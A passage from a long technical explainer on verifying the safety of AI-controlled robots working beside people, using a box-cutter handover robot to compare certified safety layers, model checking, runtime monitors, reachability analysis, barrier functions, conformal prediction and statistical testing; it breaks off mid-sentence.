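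Besides limiting speed, the layer can restrict an AI system to a safe range of actions or switch to a conventional backup controller, both of which TR 5469 describes. In *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025), a neural network steered heavy wheeled robots in normal conditions. When disturbances pushed its performance outside a preset limit, a latching switch turned the network off and activated a backup controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability.

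Such a layer is simple only if its inputs are simple. Some layers use a laser scanner, which measures distance directly, but others need AI to recognise people. NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, for example, runs its final safety decisions on hardware separate from the main AI processor, but those decisions can still depend on AI. In its demonstration with an autonomous forklift, an AI system monitors the loading area through warehouse cameras. If the forklift is inside a trailer and the system finds no workers nearby, the safety logic temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety system.

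The final decision is easy to verify, but it is correct only if the cameras and the AI have found everyone. NVIDIA added a monitor that reactivates the onboard system when it detects blocked cameras or unfamiliar images, but it does not catch the AI's high-confidence errors on ordinary images.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying conflict between AI perception, which is probabilistic, and industrial standards, which require deterministic behaviour. Its prototype runs perception, computation and control on two parallel channels and aims for performance level d. This protects people well if a circuit board fails, but less well if both channels overlook someone for the same reason.

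### The layer at the workbench

Suppose the box-cutter robot has a laser scanner, a speed limit, a force limit and a protective stop, all properly certified. These can keep the arm from hitting the worker too hard and the base from running into her. Several other mishaps would look normal to them:

| Mishap | What the distance, speed and force sensors register | Additional protection |
|---|---|---|
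| An open blade touches the worker's palm | A very light contact | A sensor that confirms the blade is retracted |
| The robot spills hot coffee on someone | A slow approach and no contact | A sealed cup and a temperature limit |
| The robot gives the cutter to a visitor who did not ask for it | A normal handover | A badge reader that identifies trained workers |

Each addition could be sound, but someone must first identify the hazard it addresses. The certified layer therefore depends on a list of hazards, which is hard to complete when the robot takes open-ended instructions.

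Stricter limits are not a good substitute. The earlier calculation for an exposed blade gave a speed of about one millimetre per second, at which the robot would need almost 22 minutes to cover the last 1.3 metres to the worker. If the layer enforced a minimum separation instead, the arm could never reach her while moving. TR 5469 describes a milder form of this problem, in which simple limits restrict an AI component so much that it merely imitates the limiter and no longer provides any benefit.

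The integrator could relax the separation rule during handovers, but the robot would then need a signal that a handover is under way. If the VLA provides that signal, safety again depends on the unverified policy. The worker could provide it instead by holding down a button while the robot approaches, but that would leave her only one hand free.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The certified layer also needs a safe action to fall back on. TR 5469 gives switching off the power as an example. This suits an arm on a stable wheeled base if its brakes engage when the power fails, but not a humanoid. A proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which a notice from MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

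A rough calculation shows the danger. Treat the humanoid as a uniform rod of height $h$ and mass $m$ that pivots at its feet. When it has tipped by an angle $\theta$, the potential energy it has lost equals its energy of rotation:

$$mg\,\frac{h}{2}(1-\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3}mh^2\omega^2$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\omega$ the speed of rotation. The top of the robot therefore moves at

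$$v = h\omega = \sqrt{3gh(1-\cos\theta)}$$

When a robot 1.7 metres tall has tipped by 30 degrees, its head is moving at about 2.6 metres per second, ten times the standard's reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second. The head has also moved 0.85 metres sideways, far enough to hit someone at the next bench. A real humanoid would fold at the joints, so the exact speed would differ, but a heavy machine would still be falling on a worker within reach.

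Sun and colleagues therefore define an emergency stop as a controlled movement to a stable posture. In their experiments, the robot had to stand with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body. Whether this works depends on the robot's state $x$ when the stop begins, so they define

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches the posture in time, without a fall or other failure} \mid x)$$

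and call a state stoppable if this probability is above a chosen threshold.

One study recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid taking an object from a cart, carrying it to another area and releasing it. The recorded states were then replayed in a simulator, and the stop was triggered from each. In an evenly spaced sample of states from 33 runs, the stop led to a fall or collision about 35% of the time. The risk was concentrated in the moments when the robot picked up or put down the object. In these simulations, the legs typically stood still while the upper body hit something, because the controller that performed the stop did not account for the robot's surroundings.

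The study did not cover handovers, but its result raises concerns about them. A robot handing something over also stands still with its arms extended, and the nearest obstacle is a person. If an emergency stop raises the arms, they could hit the person or pull an exposed blade through the person's hand.

Their neural network is meant to trigger the stop before the robot enters a state from which it cannot stop safely. On five new runs of the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but also classified 30% of the safe states as unsafe. The researchers nevertheless argue that the network can satisfy SIL 2, a safety grade roughly equivalent to performance level d, because with one setting it recognised more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation.

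This does not establish the grade. The same setting rejected 38% of the safe states, and the real robot did not reach 99%. A safety grade also depends on hardware failures and on how developers designed and checked the software, which prediction accuracy does not measure. The network and the controller that performs the stop are themselves learned, so an assessor would have to verify this layer around the learned policy too.

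### AI inside and outside the safety function

TR 5469 notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. It offers a classification based on how AI relates to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the box-cutter robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A network detects people and triggers the protective stop |
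| A2 | Supports the safety system without making its decisions | A network checks whether the scanner is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool suggests where to set the scanner's warning zones |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy's driving style changes how often the protective stop has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer counts deliveries |

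The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows an adequate set of methods. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety standards whatever the class, and the AI may continue to learn during operation. At levels A to C, all learning must happen before use, and Class III technology has no recognised route to approval.

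The argument for a certified layer is strongest if the policy belongs at level D, but the box-cutter robot's policy fits level C better. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a policy that drives the arm towards people does that. Suppose the scanner fails to detect one approach in 100,000. With one dangerous approach an hour, it would miss one every 11 years of continuous operation on average. If retraining raised the number to 100 an hour, it would miss one about every six weeks, so the worker would be at much greater risk even though the certified layer had not changed.

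TR 5469 only provides information. Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, is to contain requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The joint working group includes ISO and IEC experts on AI and functional safety. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt.

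The series is not finished. ISO lists all three parts as committee drafts on which voting has closed. The vote on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) project page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until ISO and IEC publish the series, a manufacturer that wants to use AI in a safety function has to justify its methods case by case.

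### Which assumptions the layer restores

A certified layer restores the readable specification for the quantities it controls. An engineer can test a limit such as "no faster than 250 millimetres per second", and the limit holds whether the images are familiar or unfamiliar to the policy. It also holds after the policy is retrained, provided that nobody has changed the sensors, the tool or the layer itself.

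The layer does not complete the list of hazards, and it only partly deals with changes in people's behaviour. It can limit the force of a collision even if the worker reaches out too early. But a worker who learns that the robot always stops for her may step into its path more often, relying on the scanner to detect her each time.

It also does not show whether the robot brings the right object to the right person, offers the handle and lets go at the right moment. Engineers can address some of these questions with additional safety functions, such as the blade sensor. For the rest, they need evidence about the learned policy itself.

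## What can be proved about a robot near people?

A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to try, whereas a trial shows only what the robot did during that trial. However, the proof applies only within a mathematical model of the robot, the person and their surroundings. It has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds".

*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* calls it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system, because physical systems are uncertain and people differ. Engineers therefore prove properties of smaller parts, such as the rule for letting go of a cutter or the arm's path over the next half second. Each proof is based on a model, so an assessor has to know what the model includes, what was proved from it, and what the engineers assumed about the worker.

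### Model checking the rules of a handover

In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a set of states with permitted steps between them, and writes each requirement as a logical formula. A program then searches every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample.

A small model of the box-cutter handover needs only two variables. The robot is approaching, offering the cutter, opening its gripper or withdrawing. The worker's hand is either on the handle or off it. The rules are:

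- The robot approaches and then offers the cutter.
- If its sensor detects a hand on the handle, it opens the gripper at the next step. Otherwise it keeps offering.
- After opening the gripper, it withdraws.
- The worker can take hold only while the robot is offering the cutter, but she can let go at any step.

The requirement is that the gripper never opens unless her hand is on the handle:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{opening} \rightarrow \text{hand on handle})$$

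Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and the arrow means "implies". The rules seem to satisfy this, because the robot waits until it has detected the hand. A model checker nevertheless finds a counterexample:

| Step | Robot | Worker's hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approaching | Off the handle |
| 2 | Offering | Off the handle |
| 3 | Offering | On the handle |
| 4 | Opening | Off the handle |

The sensor detects the hand at step 3, but the worker lets go just as the gripper starts to open, and the cutter falls. A tester could watch hundreds of handovers without seeing anyone let go at that instant.

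The engineer can repair the proof by assuming that a worker who takes hold keeps hold for at least one more step. The requirement is then met, but only if she behaves as assumed. The engineer can instead redesign the gripper so that it opens only while it senses a steady pull, and model the check and the opening as a single step. This proof needs no assumption about the worker, but the model leaves out the few milliseconds between the sensor reading and the motor's response. Someone has to show by measurement that this delay is harmless.

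A gripper that never opened would also satisfy the requirement, but the worker could never take the cutter. Engineers therefore add liveness requirements, which state that something desirable eventually happens. Here, the gripper must eventually open if she keeps holding the handle.

The model can include a learned policy without describing how it works. The engineer lets the policy request any mode at any step and adds a separate rule that blocks the gripper from opening unless a hand is on the handle. If the requirement holds in this model, it holds for every policy, an advantage shared by a certified outer layer. But the proof does not show whether the robot will offer the person the handle or the blade.

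Realistic models are larger. Webster and colleagues built their model by hand, included the person's gaze, hand pressure and location, and analysed it with PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of meeting a requirement. Each extra yes-or-no detail can double the number of states, so ten more could turn the eight combinations above into 8,192. Physical details such as the motion of a slipping object are hard to include, so they also checked their requirements in simulation and with a real robot.

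### From a hazard to a formula

Someone has to derive the formulas from the list of hazards, and this takes judgement. In *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues did this for a robot that helps people get dressed. They took 146 requirements in ordinary English from a hazard analysis and rewrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into logic. This produced 117 distinct formal requirements, because some sentences contained several requirements and others duplicated each other.

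One sentence required the robot to detect possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy". The researchers set this at a probability of at least 0.9, based on the experience of an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory. A robot that missed one impending collision in ten would therefore pass. They defined "timely" as five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. A proof that the robot meets these formulas would be only as useful as the numbers in them, but an assessor can challenge a specific number more easily than a phrase like "high accuracy".

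Another requirement is that the robot must stop immediately if it loses track of the user. A moving arm needs time to brake, so if "immediately" means within the same time step, that step must last at least as long as the braking. About 70% of the formal requirements contain "immediately" or "before", so most of them depend on how the model represents time.

### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

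A programmer can introduce errors when turning a correct rule into code. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) removes this source of error for a runtime monitor, the software that watches a robot during operation and intervenes. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a language in which the same definitions can be run as a program and used in proofs that a computer checks.

The monitor receives the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It compares the first three with thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels:

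| Risk level | Trigger | Permitted actions | Action selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No person nearby, and speed and force within limits | Any of the four | Continue |
| Warning | A person within the warning distance, or excessive speed | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | A person within the stop distance, or excessive force | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
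| Emergency | The emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

If several triggers apply, the most serious one determines the level. The monitor then takes the least restrictive action that this level permits. Rashid proved the following properties:

- The monitor never selects an action that the risk level forbids.
- The same readings always lead to the same action, and each risk level leads to the action in the table.
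- The robot continues without restriction only if the level is "safe".
- No permitted action would be less restrictive than the one selected.
- A further violation never lowers the risk level.

The main theorems hold for any thresholds, even absurd ones. A monitor with a force limit of 10,000 newtons would still have all the properties on the list. The proof does not cover the choice of thresholds or the accuracy of the sensing, whether the readings come from a laser scanner or from a vision-language model that interprets camera images. If a camera places a worker's hand half a metre too far away, the monitor will still behave as proved, but with the wrong distance as input.

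The four levels are also poorly suited to handovers. With an ordinary stop distance, the monitor would halt the arm before every handover. If the engineer reduced that distance almost to zero, the monitor would only slow an arm carrying an open blade towards the worker's palm.

Rashid tested the monitor on seven scripted situations and has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors. The theorems are modest, since most follow directly from the table, but they rule out programming mistakes, such as a forgotten combination of readings, in a component that has to work when everything else has failed.

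The monitor also checks each moment separately. It does not calculate where the arm and the hand could be by the time the robot has stopped, so the thresholds have to allow for any movement before then.

### Reachability: everywhere the person could be

Reachability analysis calculates a system's forward reachable set, which *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) defines as all the states the system could be in after a given time. For a worker, this set covers every place any part of her body could be at that time.

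Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, present SARA shield, which builds on an earlier tool called SaRA. In its basic form, which avoids all contact with a moving robot, the method repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. Sensors measure the position of each body part. The software surrounds each part with a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, that allows for measurement error and delay.
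2. The software expands each capsule in every direction at 1.6 metres per second, up to the moment when the robot could have come to a halt.
3. It takes the robot's next small movement, adds a complete braking manoeuvre, and calculates all the space the arm could occupy along the way.
4. If the two sets never meet, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the software verified earlier.

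The proof works by induction. The robot starts at rest. It makes each new movement only if the software has verified a way to stop afterwards, so it always has a safe stop available. This holds whatever the learned policy outputs, even if the output changes several times a second.

A one-dimensional example shows how the arm's speed matters. Suppose the worker's hand is 50 centimetres from the gripper. The sensor's reading is 0.05 seconds old and could be wrong by 2 centimetres.

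| | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to brake | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Distance the hand could travel | 1.6 × (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.40 m | 1.6 × (0.05 + 0.4) = 0.72 m |
| Braking distance of the arm | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| Measurement error | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Total | 0.47 m | 0.94 m |
| Result with 0.50 m available | Permitted | Refused |

This calculation resembles the separation formula in ISO 10218, but the software runs it for each body part and the arm's actual path, more than a hundred times a second. The robot can therefore keep working much closer to people.

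### Allowing contact without losing the proof

A rule that forbids contact also prevents the arm from moving during the last part of a handover. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots alongside people, therefore includes a mode that slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. At that speed, the arm would take 20 seconds to cover the last ten centimetres.

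SARA shield is a faster alternative that permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the robot could clamp the person. The software uses reachability analysis to rule out clamping, for example when the gap between the arm and the bench is wider than the worker's forearm, or when the arm is moving away from the bench. If it cannot rule out clamping, it applies the stricter limit.

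To measure the benefit, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated how much of its planned motion a robot with a blunt tool would have completed beside them, compared with a robot that had no restrictions:

| Rule | Share of the motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever someone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
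| Never exceed 250 mm/s | 38.5% |
| Stop only when the reachable sets meet | 59.2% |
| Permit contact, but treat every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Permit contact, and distinguish clamping from free contact | 92.6% |

Results on a real robot arm were similar, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping whenever the sets met. The researchers also drove the arm into a force-measuring device and a pendulum, and no reading exceeded its limit.

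These collision tests confirm the energy calculations, but they do not show whether the system can find people. The researchers entered the position of the body part manually for the force measurements and used a motion-tracking system to get positions in the trials beside people. A mobile robot in an assembly hall would normally have to rely on its own cameras and scanners.

The proof for the contact mode also assumes that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. Even a valid proof therefore does not rule out one of the mishaps on the box-cutter robot's list, in which a startled worker jerks her hand into the blade and is cut.

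The framework's energy limits for blunt and wedge-shaped tools rest on different standards of harm. For a hand that is free to recoil, the framework permits 2.0 joules with a wedge-shaped tool but only 0.49 with a blunt one. The blunt limit comes from ISO's values, while the wedge limit comes from experiments on skin damage that used a substitute for human skin. A wedge within its limit could therefore still hurt. Like the force limits, the energy limits do not cover the slicing motion of a blade.

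### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the boundary

Reachability gives a yes-or-no answer for each proposed movement. A control barrier function instead tells the robot how quickly it may use up its safety margin. Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Nudge*, state the condition as

$$h(f(x,u)) - h(x) \ge -\gamma(h(x))$$

where $x$ is the current state, $u$ the robot's action and $f(x,u)$ the next state. The function $h$ measures the safety margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The function $\gamma$ sets how much of the margin the robot may use in one step. The proof requires that at least one available action satisfies the inequality in every safe state.

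Suppose the gripper must stay at least 5 centimetres from a motionless hand. If $d$ is the distance in metres, then $h = d - 0.05$. Let each step last 0.1 seconds and choose $\gamma(h) = 0.1h$, so that the robot may use at most a tenth of its margin per step. An approach at speed $u$ shortens the distance by $0.1u$, and the inequality becomes

$$-0.1u \ge -0.1h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \le h$$

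At a distance of 55 centimetres, the gripper may move at 0.5 metres per second. At 15 centimetres, it may move at 0.1. Because at least nine tenths of the margin remains after each step, it never falls below zero:

$$h_t \ge 0.9^t\,h_0 \ge 0$$

A safety filter can enforce this rule by capping the learned policy's speed at $h$, just as a certified layer caps it at a fixed limit.

The result changes if the hand can move. Jin and colleagues allow for errors in the model by subtracting a robustness margin $\sigma$ from the left-hand side of the inequality. If the real margin never falls short of the predicted one by more than $\sigma$, the guarantee also holds for the real system. In this example, a hand that approaches at up to $w$ metres per second requires $\sigma = 0.1w$, so the rule becomes

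$$u \le h - w$$

If the engineer assumes the hand moves at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the gripper can come as close as 25 centimetres to the hand and must back away if the hand comes closer. With the standard assumption of 1.6 metres per second, it has to stop 1.65 metres away. A less cautious $\gamma$ would allow a closer approach, but the arm would have to retreat very suddenly, which a real arm may be unable to do because of its inertia.

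The margin can measure something other than distance. Jin and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a barrier function for a robot that reaches between bottles on a crowded shelf. The robot may push the bottles as long as none tilts by more than 15 degrees. They tested it only in simulation and only on objects. A similar function for a handover could measure the force on the worker's hand. But training it would require examples of failures, which developers would have to collect with simulated or substitute hands to avoid hurting people.

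A learned barrier function also needs its own proof, because the inequality has to hold in every safe state and training checks it only on samples.

### Why safety filters became neural networks

Engineers can calculate a safety filter without any training by treating the interaction as a game. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the equation

$$V(x) = \min\left\{ g(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\, V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \right\}$$

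Here $g(x)$ is the current safety margin, $u$ is the robot's action and $w$ is the person's action. $V(x)$ is the smaller of the current margin and the margin that remains after the robot's best action and the person's worst response. If $V(x)$ is at least zero, the robot can stay safe indefinitely, even if the person tries to cause a collision. This method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

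*SHARP* (2021) uses the result in a "least-restrictive" filter. The robot may follow any policy until its next action could take it out of the safe set. The filter then replaces that action with one from a backup policy that keeps the robot safe against the worst human action.

The usual way to solve the equation is to divide the space of possible states into a grid. According to Hu, this becomes impractical beyond seven dimensions. An arm with seven joints already has 14, because each joint has a position and a speed, and the worker would add more. With 20 grid points in each dimension, seven dimensions require about 1.3 billion points and 14 require more than a quintillion.

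Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate $V$. These networks can handle more dimensions, but they lack a guarantee. Conformal prediction can provide a statistical bound instead of a proof.

### Conformal prediction: from proof to probability

Suppose a network predicts where a worker's wrist will be in 0.4 seconds. An engineer tests it on 999 recorded movements held out of training. If the 990th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the engineer draws a sphere with that radius around each new prediction. The next wrist position has at least a 99% probability of lying inside its sphere.

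The method works with any network, however badly designed, because a poor network produces larger spheres. But the new movement has to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that all of them come from the same source in the same way. High reliability also requires many recordings, at least 9,999 for a failure probability of one in 10,000.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, used conformal prediction to shrink the sets that SARA shield has to avoid. Their system estimates a person's pose from camera images and predicts the next 0.4 seconds of movement. The spheres grow when the network is less certain. The typical set had a volume of 0.09 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.69 cubic metres under the standard assumption that a person can move in any direction at 2.0 metres per second.

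The researchers then estimated how often the system would wrongly approve a movement that led to contact. They replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot and found four dangerous failures. They calculated, with 99.999% confidence, an upper bound of 9.5 dangerous failures in ten million hours, which is below the limit of ten for performance level d. They describe the result as "necessary but not sufficient" for that level, because the system has only one channel and no backup hardware.

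The bound depends heavily on the conditions of the test:

- The calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, so the bound does not establish how well the method works for a varied workforce.
- The researchers removed all movements faster than 2.0 metres per second, which could include a startled worker snatching her hand away.
- The simulated person spent only 2.3 minutes per hour in the robot's path. If a worker at the bench spent 23 minutes there and the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be almost ten times too high for level d.

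The learned prediction's smaller sets let the robot work closer to people, but the bound on dangerous failures was nearly six times as high as with the standard assumption about human speed. Under that assumption, the same test gave a bound of 1.6 dangerous failures in ten million hours.

### Verifying a filter that infers intentions

A robot can be less cautious if it can infer what someone is trying to do. A worker who is reaching for a screwdriver is unlikely to grab the cutter at the same moment. Hu studied a filter that keeps a probability for each possible intention, ignores intentions whose probability falls below a threshold, and protects only against actions that fit the remaining ones.

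The test simulated a car and a person crossing the road. The car did not know whether the person was walking or riding a Segway, or which of nine points the person was heading for. A simulated opponent had learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain. The car stayed safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a learned filter that ignored intentions, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%. The less cautious filter was also safer in this test, perhaps because training a network against every conceivable human action gives poor results.

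To obtain a guarantee, Hu drew $N$ random starting situations, simulated each one and counted the failures $k$. The true failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$. If this probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower. With 438 failures in 20,000 simulations, Hu certified a safety rate of 97.34%.

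Many failures happened because the car misjudged the person's intention, so Hu trained a classifier to recognise starting situations where it was likely to do so. When the filter operated only in the remaining situations, failures fell to 107 in 20,000 and the certified rate rose to 99.21%. The classifier rejected about 5% of situations, where the car would need a more cautious backup or a human driver.

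A rate of 99.21% would be far too low for a sharp tool. If a worker took the cutter from a handover robot forty times a shift, the same certificate would allow a failure about every third shift. The certificate also applies only to the simulated opponent that Hu used. Hu argues that less aggressive people would probably cause fewer failures, but this is an empirical expectation, not part of the guarantee.

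Both uses of conformal prediction have difficulty with people who adapt to the robot. Hu's guarantee assumes that the filter does not change how interactions unfold. Once a worker changes her habits around the robot, the recorded or simulated movements no longer represent how she moves.

### Verifying the policy network itself

All these methods put a check around the policy, whereas neural-network verifiers examine the network directly. They take a range of inputs and try to prove that every output stays within a limit. Suppose a network with one neuron calculates the gripper's speed from the distance $d$ as $\max(0,\,2d-0.1)$, and the speed limit is 0.1 metres per second. For distances between 0.05 and 0.10 metres, the speed is between 0 and 0.1 metres per second, so the limit holds for every distance in that range.

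Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A well-known early success was with aircraft collision avoidance networks that had five inputs and 300 neurons each. Later tools can verify much larger image classifiers, but usually only for very small changes to a given image. A typical VLA has billions of parameters and takes whole images and sentences as input.

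Besides size, another obstacle is defining which images a proof must cover. To prove that the robot slows down whenever a hand is near the blade, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that show a hand near a blade, in any lighting and from any angle, and nobody has a formula for that set. A proof about small changes to one photograph would not even cover the same scene photographed after the camera was remounted.

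### Too cautious or too trusting?

Critics can object to these guarantees whatever engineers assume about the worker. If engineers assume that she might do anything, the robot barely moves. If they assume that she behaves sensibly, the guarantee depends on a claim about people that nobody has proved.

The first complaint is now weaker. SARA shield completed 92.6% of its planned motion, compared with 6.8% for a simple stop zone. Part of that gain, the rise from 82.3% to 92.6%, came from working out where clamping was geometrically impossible, which required no new assumption about behaviour. By contrast, the gains of the camera-based system and Hu's filter come from predicting people, so they last only as long as people remain predictable.

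The second complaint is harder to answer. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, describes methods that model the person as an adversary, a collaborator or an agent with uncertain behaviour, and others that leave the person out of the model. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) offers a compromise by defining safety relative to backup behaviours that people can be expected to fall back on. In a handover, the worker's backup behaviour might be to hold her hand still if the arm does something unexpected. This approach still relies on an assumption about her, but a less demanding one than a prediction of everything she will do.

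The best reply is that a stated assumption can be measured, and sometimes monitored while the robot is working. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* argues that explicit assumptions expose the limits of a guarantee and help engineers design systems that degrade gracefully when an assumption fails. How well this works depends on whether the robot can detect the failure in time:

| Assumption about the worker | Can the robot detect in time that it is false? |
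|---|---|
| She keeps hold of the handle while the gripper opens | Often, with a force sensor in the gripper |
| No part of her body moves faster than 1.6 m/s | Only once the fast movement has begun |
| She does not move into a hurtful contact | Hardly, because the contact itself may be the first sign |
| She moves like the people in the calibration data | Partly, because a monitor can flag unusual poses but may miss unusual intentions |

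The second row shows how little time there may be. In the earlier example, the software approved an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second because the hand could travel at most 40 centimetres before the arm stopped. A hand moving at 3 metres per second would cover 75 centimetres in that time and could hit the arm while it was still moving.

The complaint about trust is therefore justified for sudden movements, and better mathematics will not resolve it. Engineers have to make sure that a broken assumption does not lead directly to an injury. A self-retracting blade also helps here, because a worker who jerks into the arm when startled may then get only a bruise. Engineers need to observe workers at a particular bench to find out how often they startle, let go early or reach faster than 1.6 metres per second.

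## How much can simulation and physical trials show?

In a physical trial, a real person takes the cutter from a real robot, so the assessor doesn't have to guess how fast her hand moves or when she lets go. But serious accidents should be so rare that an assessor could watch for years without seeing one. Simulation can cover far more handovers, including some that would be too dangerous to try, but it replaces the robot, the cutter and the worker with models.

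### How many hours without an accident are enough?

Suppose that dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. An assessor who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

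To show that dangerous events occur less than once per million hours, the assessor needs about 3 million hours of operation without one. A single robot working day and night would take some 340 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about four months. If one dangerous event occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

The same reasoning applies to separate attempts. If each handover succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ successes in a row have probability $p^n$, and the lowest success rate that the assessor cannot rule out is $0.05^{1/n}$. The last column below assumes 40 handovers per shift.

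| Successes without a failure | Success rate shown with 95% confidence | Failures that could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 86% | 5 or 6 per shift |
| 100 | above 97% | about 1 per shift |
| 1,000 | above 99.7% | about 1 every 8 shifts |
| 30,000 | above 99.99% | about 1 every 250 shifts |

Both calculations assume that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly, the count restarts from zero after retraining, so a developer who updated the fleet of 1,000 every month would never reach the four months needed.

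One dangerous failure per million hours is also the upper limit for performance level d, but this is only an analogy. A performance level applies to a single safety function, not to a policy's whole behaviour, and a robot may offer the cutter blade first while every safety function works. Engineers also calculate performance levels mainly from component failure rates and circuit redundancy, so the calculation doesn't count a policy misreading a request when no component has failed.

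A safety function can nevertheless shorten the trials. Suppose the protective stop misses one dangerous approach in 10,000. The policy could then cause one dangerous approach every 100 hours, and only one per million hours would get past the stop. Showing that the policy meets that 100-hour rate takes about 300 hours of trials without a dangerous approach. This works only for hazards that the stop can detect, and only if the stop and the policy do not fail for the same reason.

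### Coverage: which situations have the tests reached?

Random tests mostly repeat ordinary events. Chip designers use coverage-driven verification to avoid this. They record which requirements, situations and lines of code their tests have reached, then write new tests for the gaps.

*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a simulated handover by BERT 2, a humanoid torso with two arms. The person asks for an object, and the robot picks it up and holds it out. When the person says she is ready, the robot checks her gaze, the position of her hand and her pull on the object. It should let go only if all three are right.

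The researchers generated tests in three ways. They first let the simulated person act at random, then made sure she at least activated the robot. Finally, they used a model checker to find paths through the whole handover and turned the person's part of each path into a test.

| Tests | Robot should have let go | Robot hit the person at more than 250 mm/s | Gripper closed too near a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
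| 100 random | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 random, robot always activated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 from the formal model | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two hundred random tests never reached the release step, because a person acting at random rarely completes the steps before it. One of the four model-based tests exposed a dangerous collision. But only the purely random tests found the gripper closing near a hand, which the engineers had not thought to test for, so an assessor needs both random and model-based tests.

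Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a learned policy has been tested, because almost the same calculations run for every image. The assessor has to count the situations tested instead. For the box cutter, these might combine two tool orientations, two worker postures, three kinds of lighting and three things the worker's hand might do, which makes 36 combinations. The assessor can then see which combinations nobody has tested, but not whether the list omits a factor that matters.

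### Searching for rare failures

A search algorithm can use the result of one simulation to choose the next. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searched for worker mistakes that would defeat a workplace's safety measures. The worker carried parts between a storage station and a robot arm while a driverless vehicle took the finished parts away. Six steps chosen from four actions gave 4,096 sequences. The researchers removed the impossible ones, such as putting down a part before picking it up, leaving 266.

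They scored the risk at each moment as

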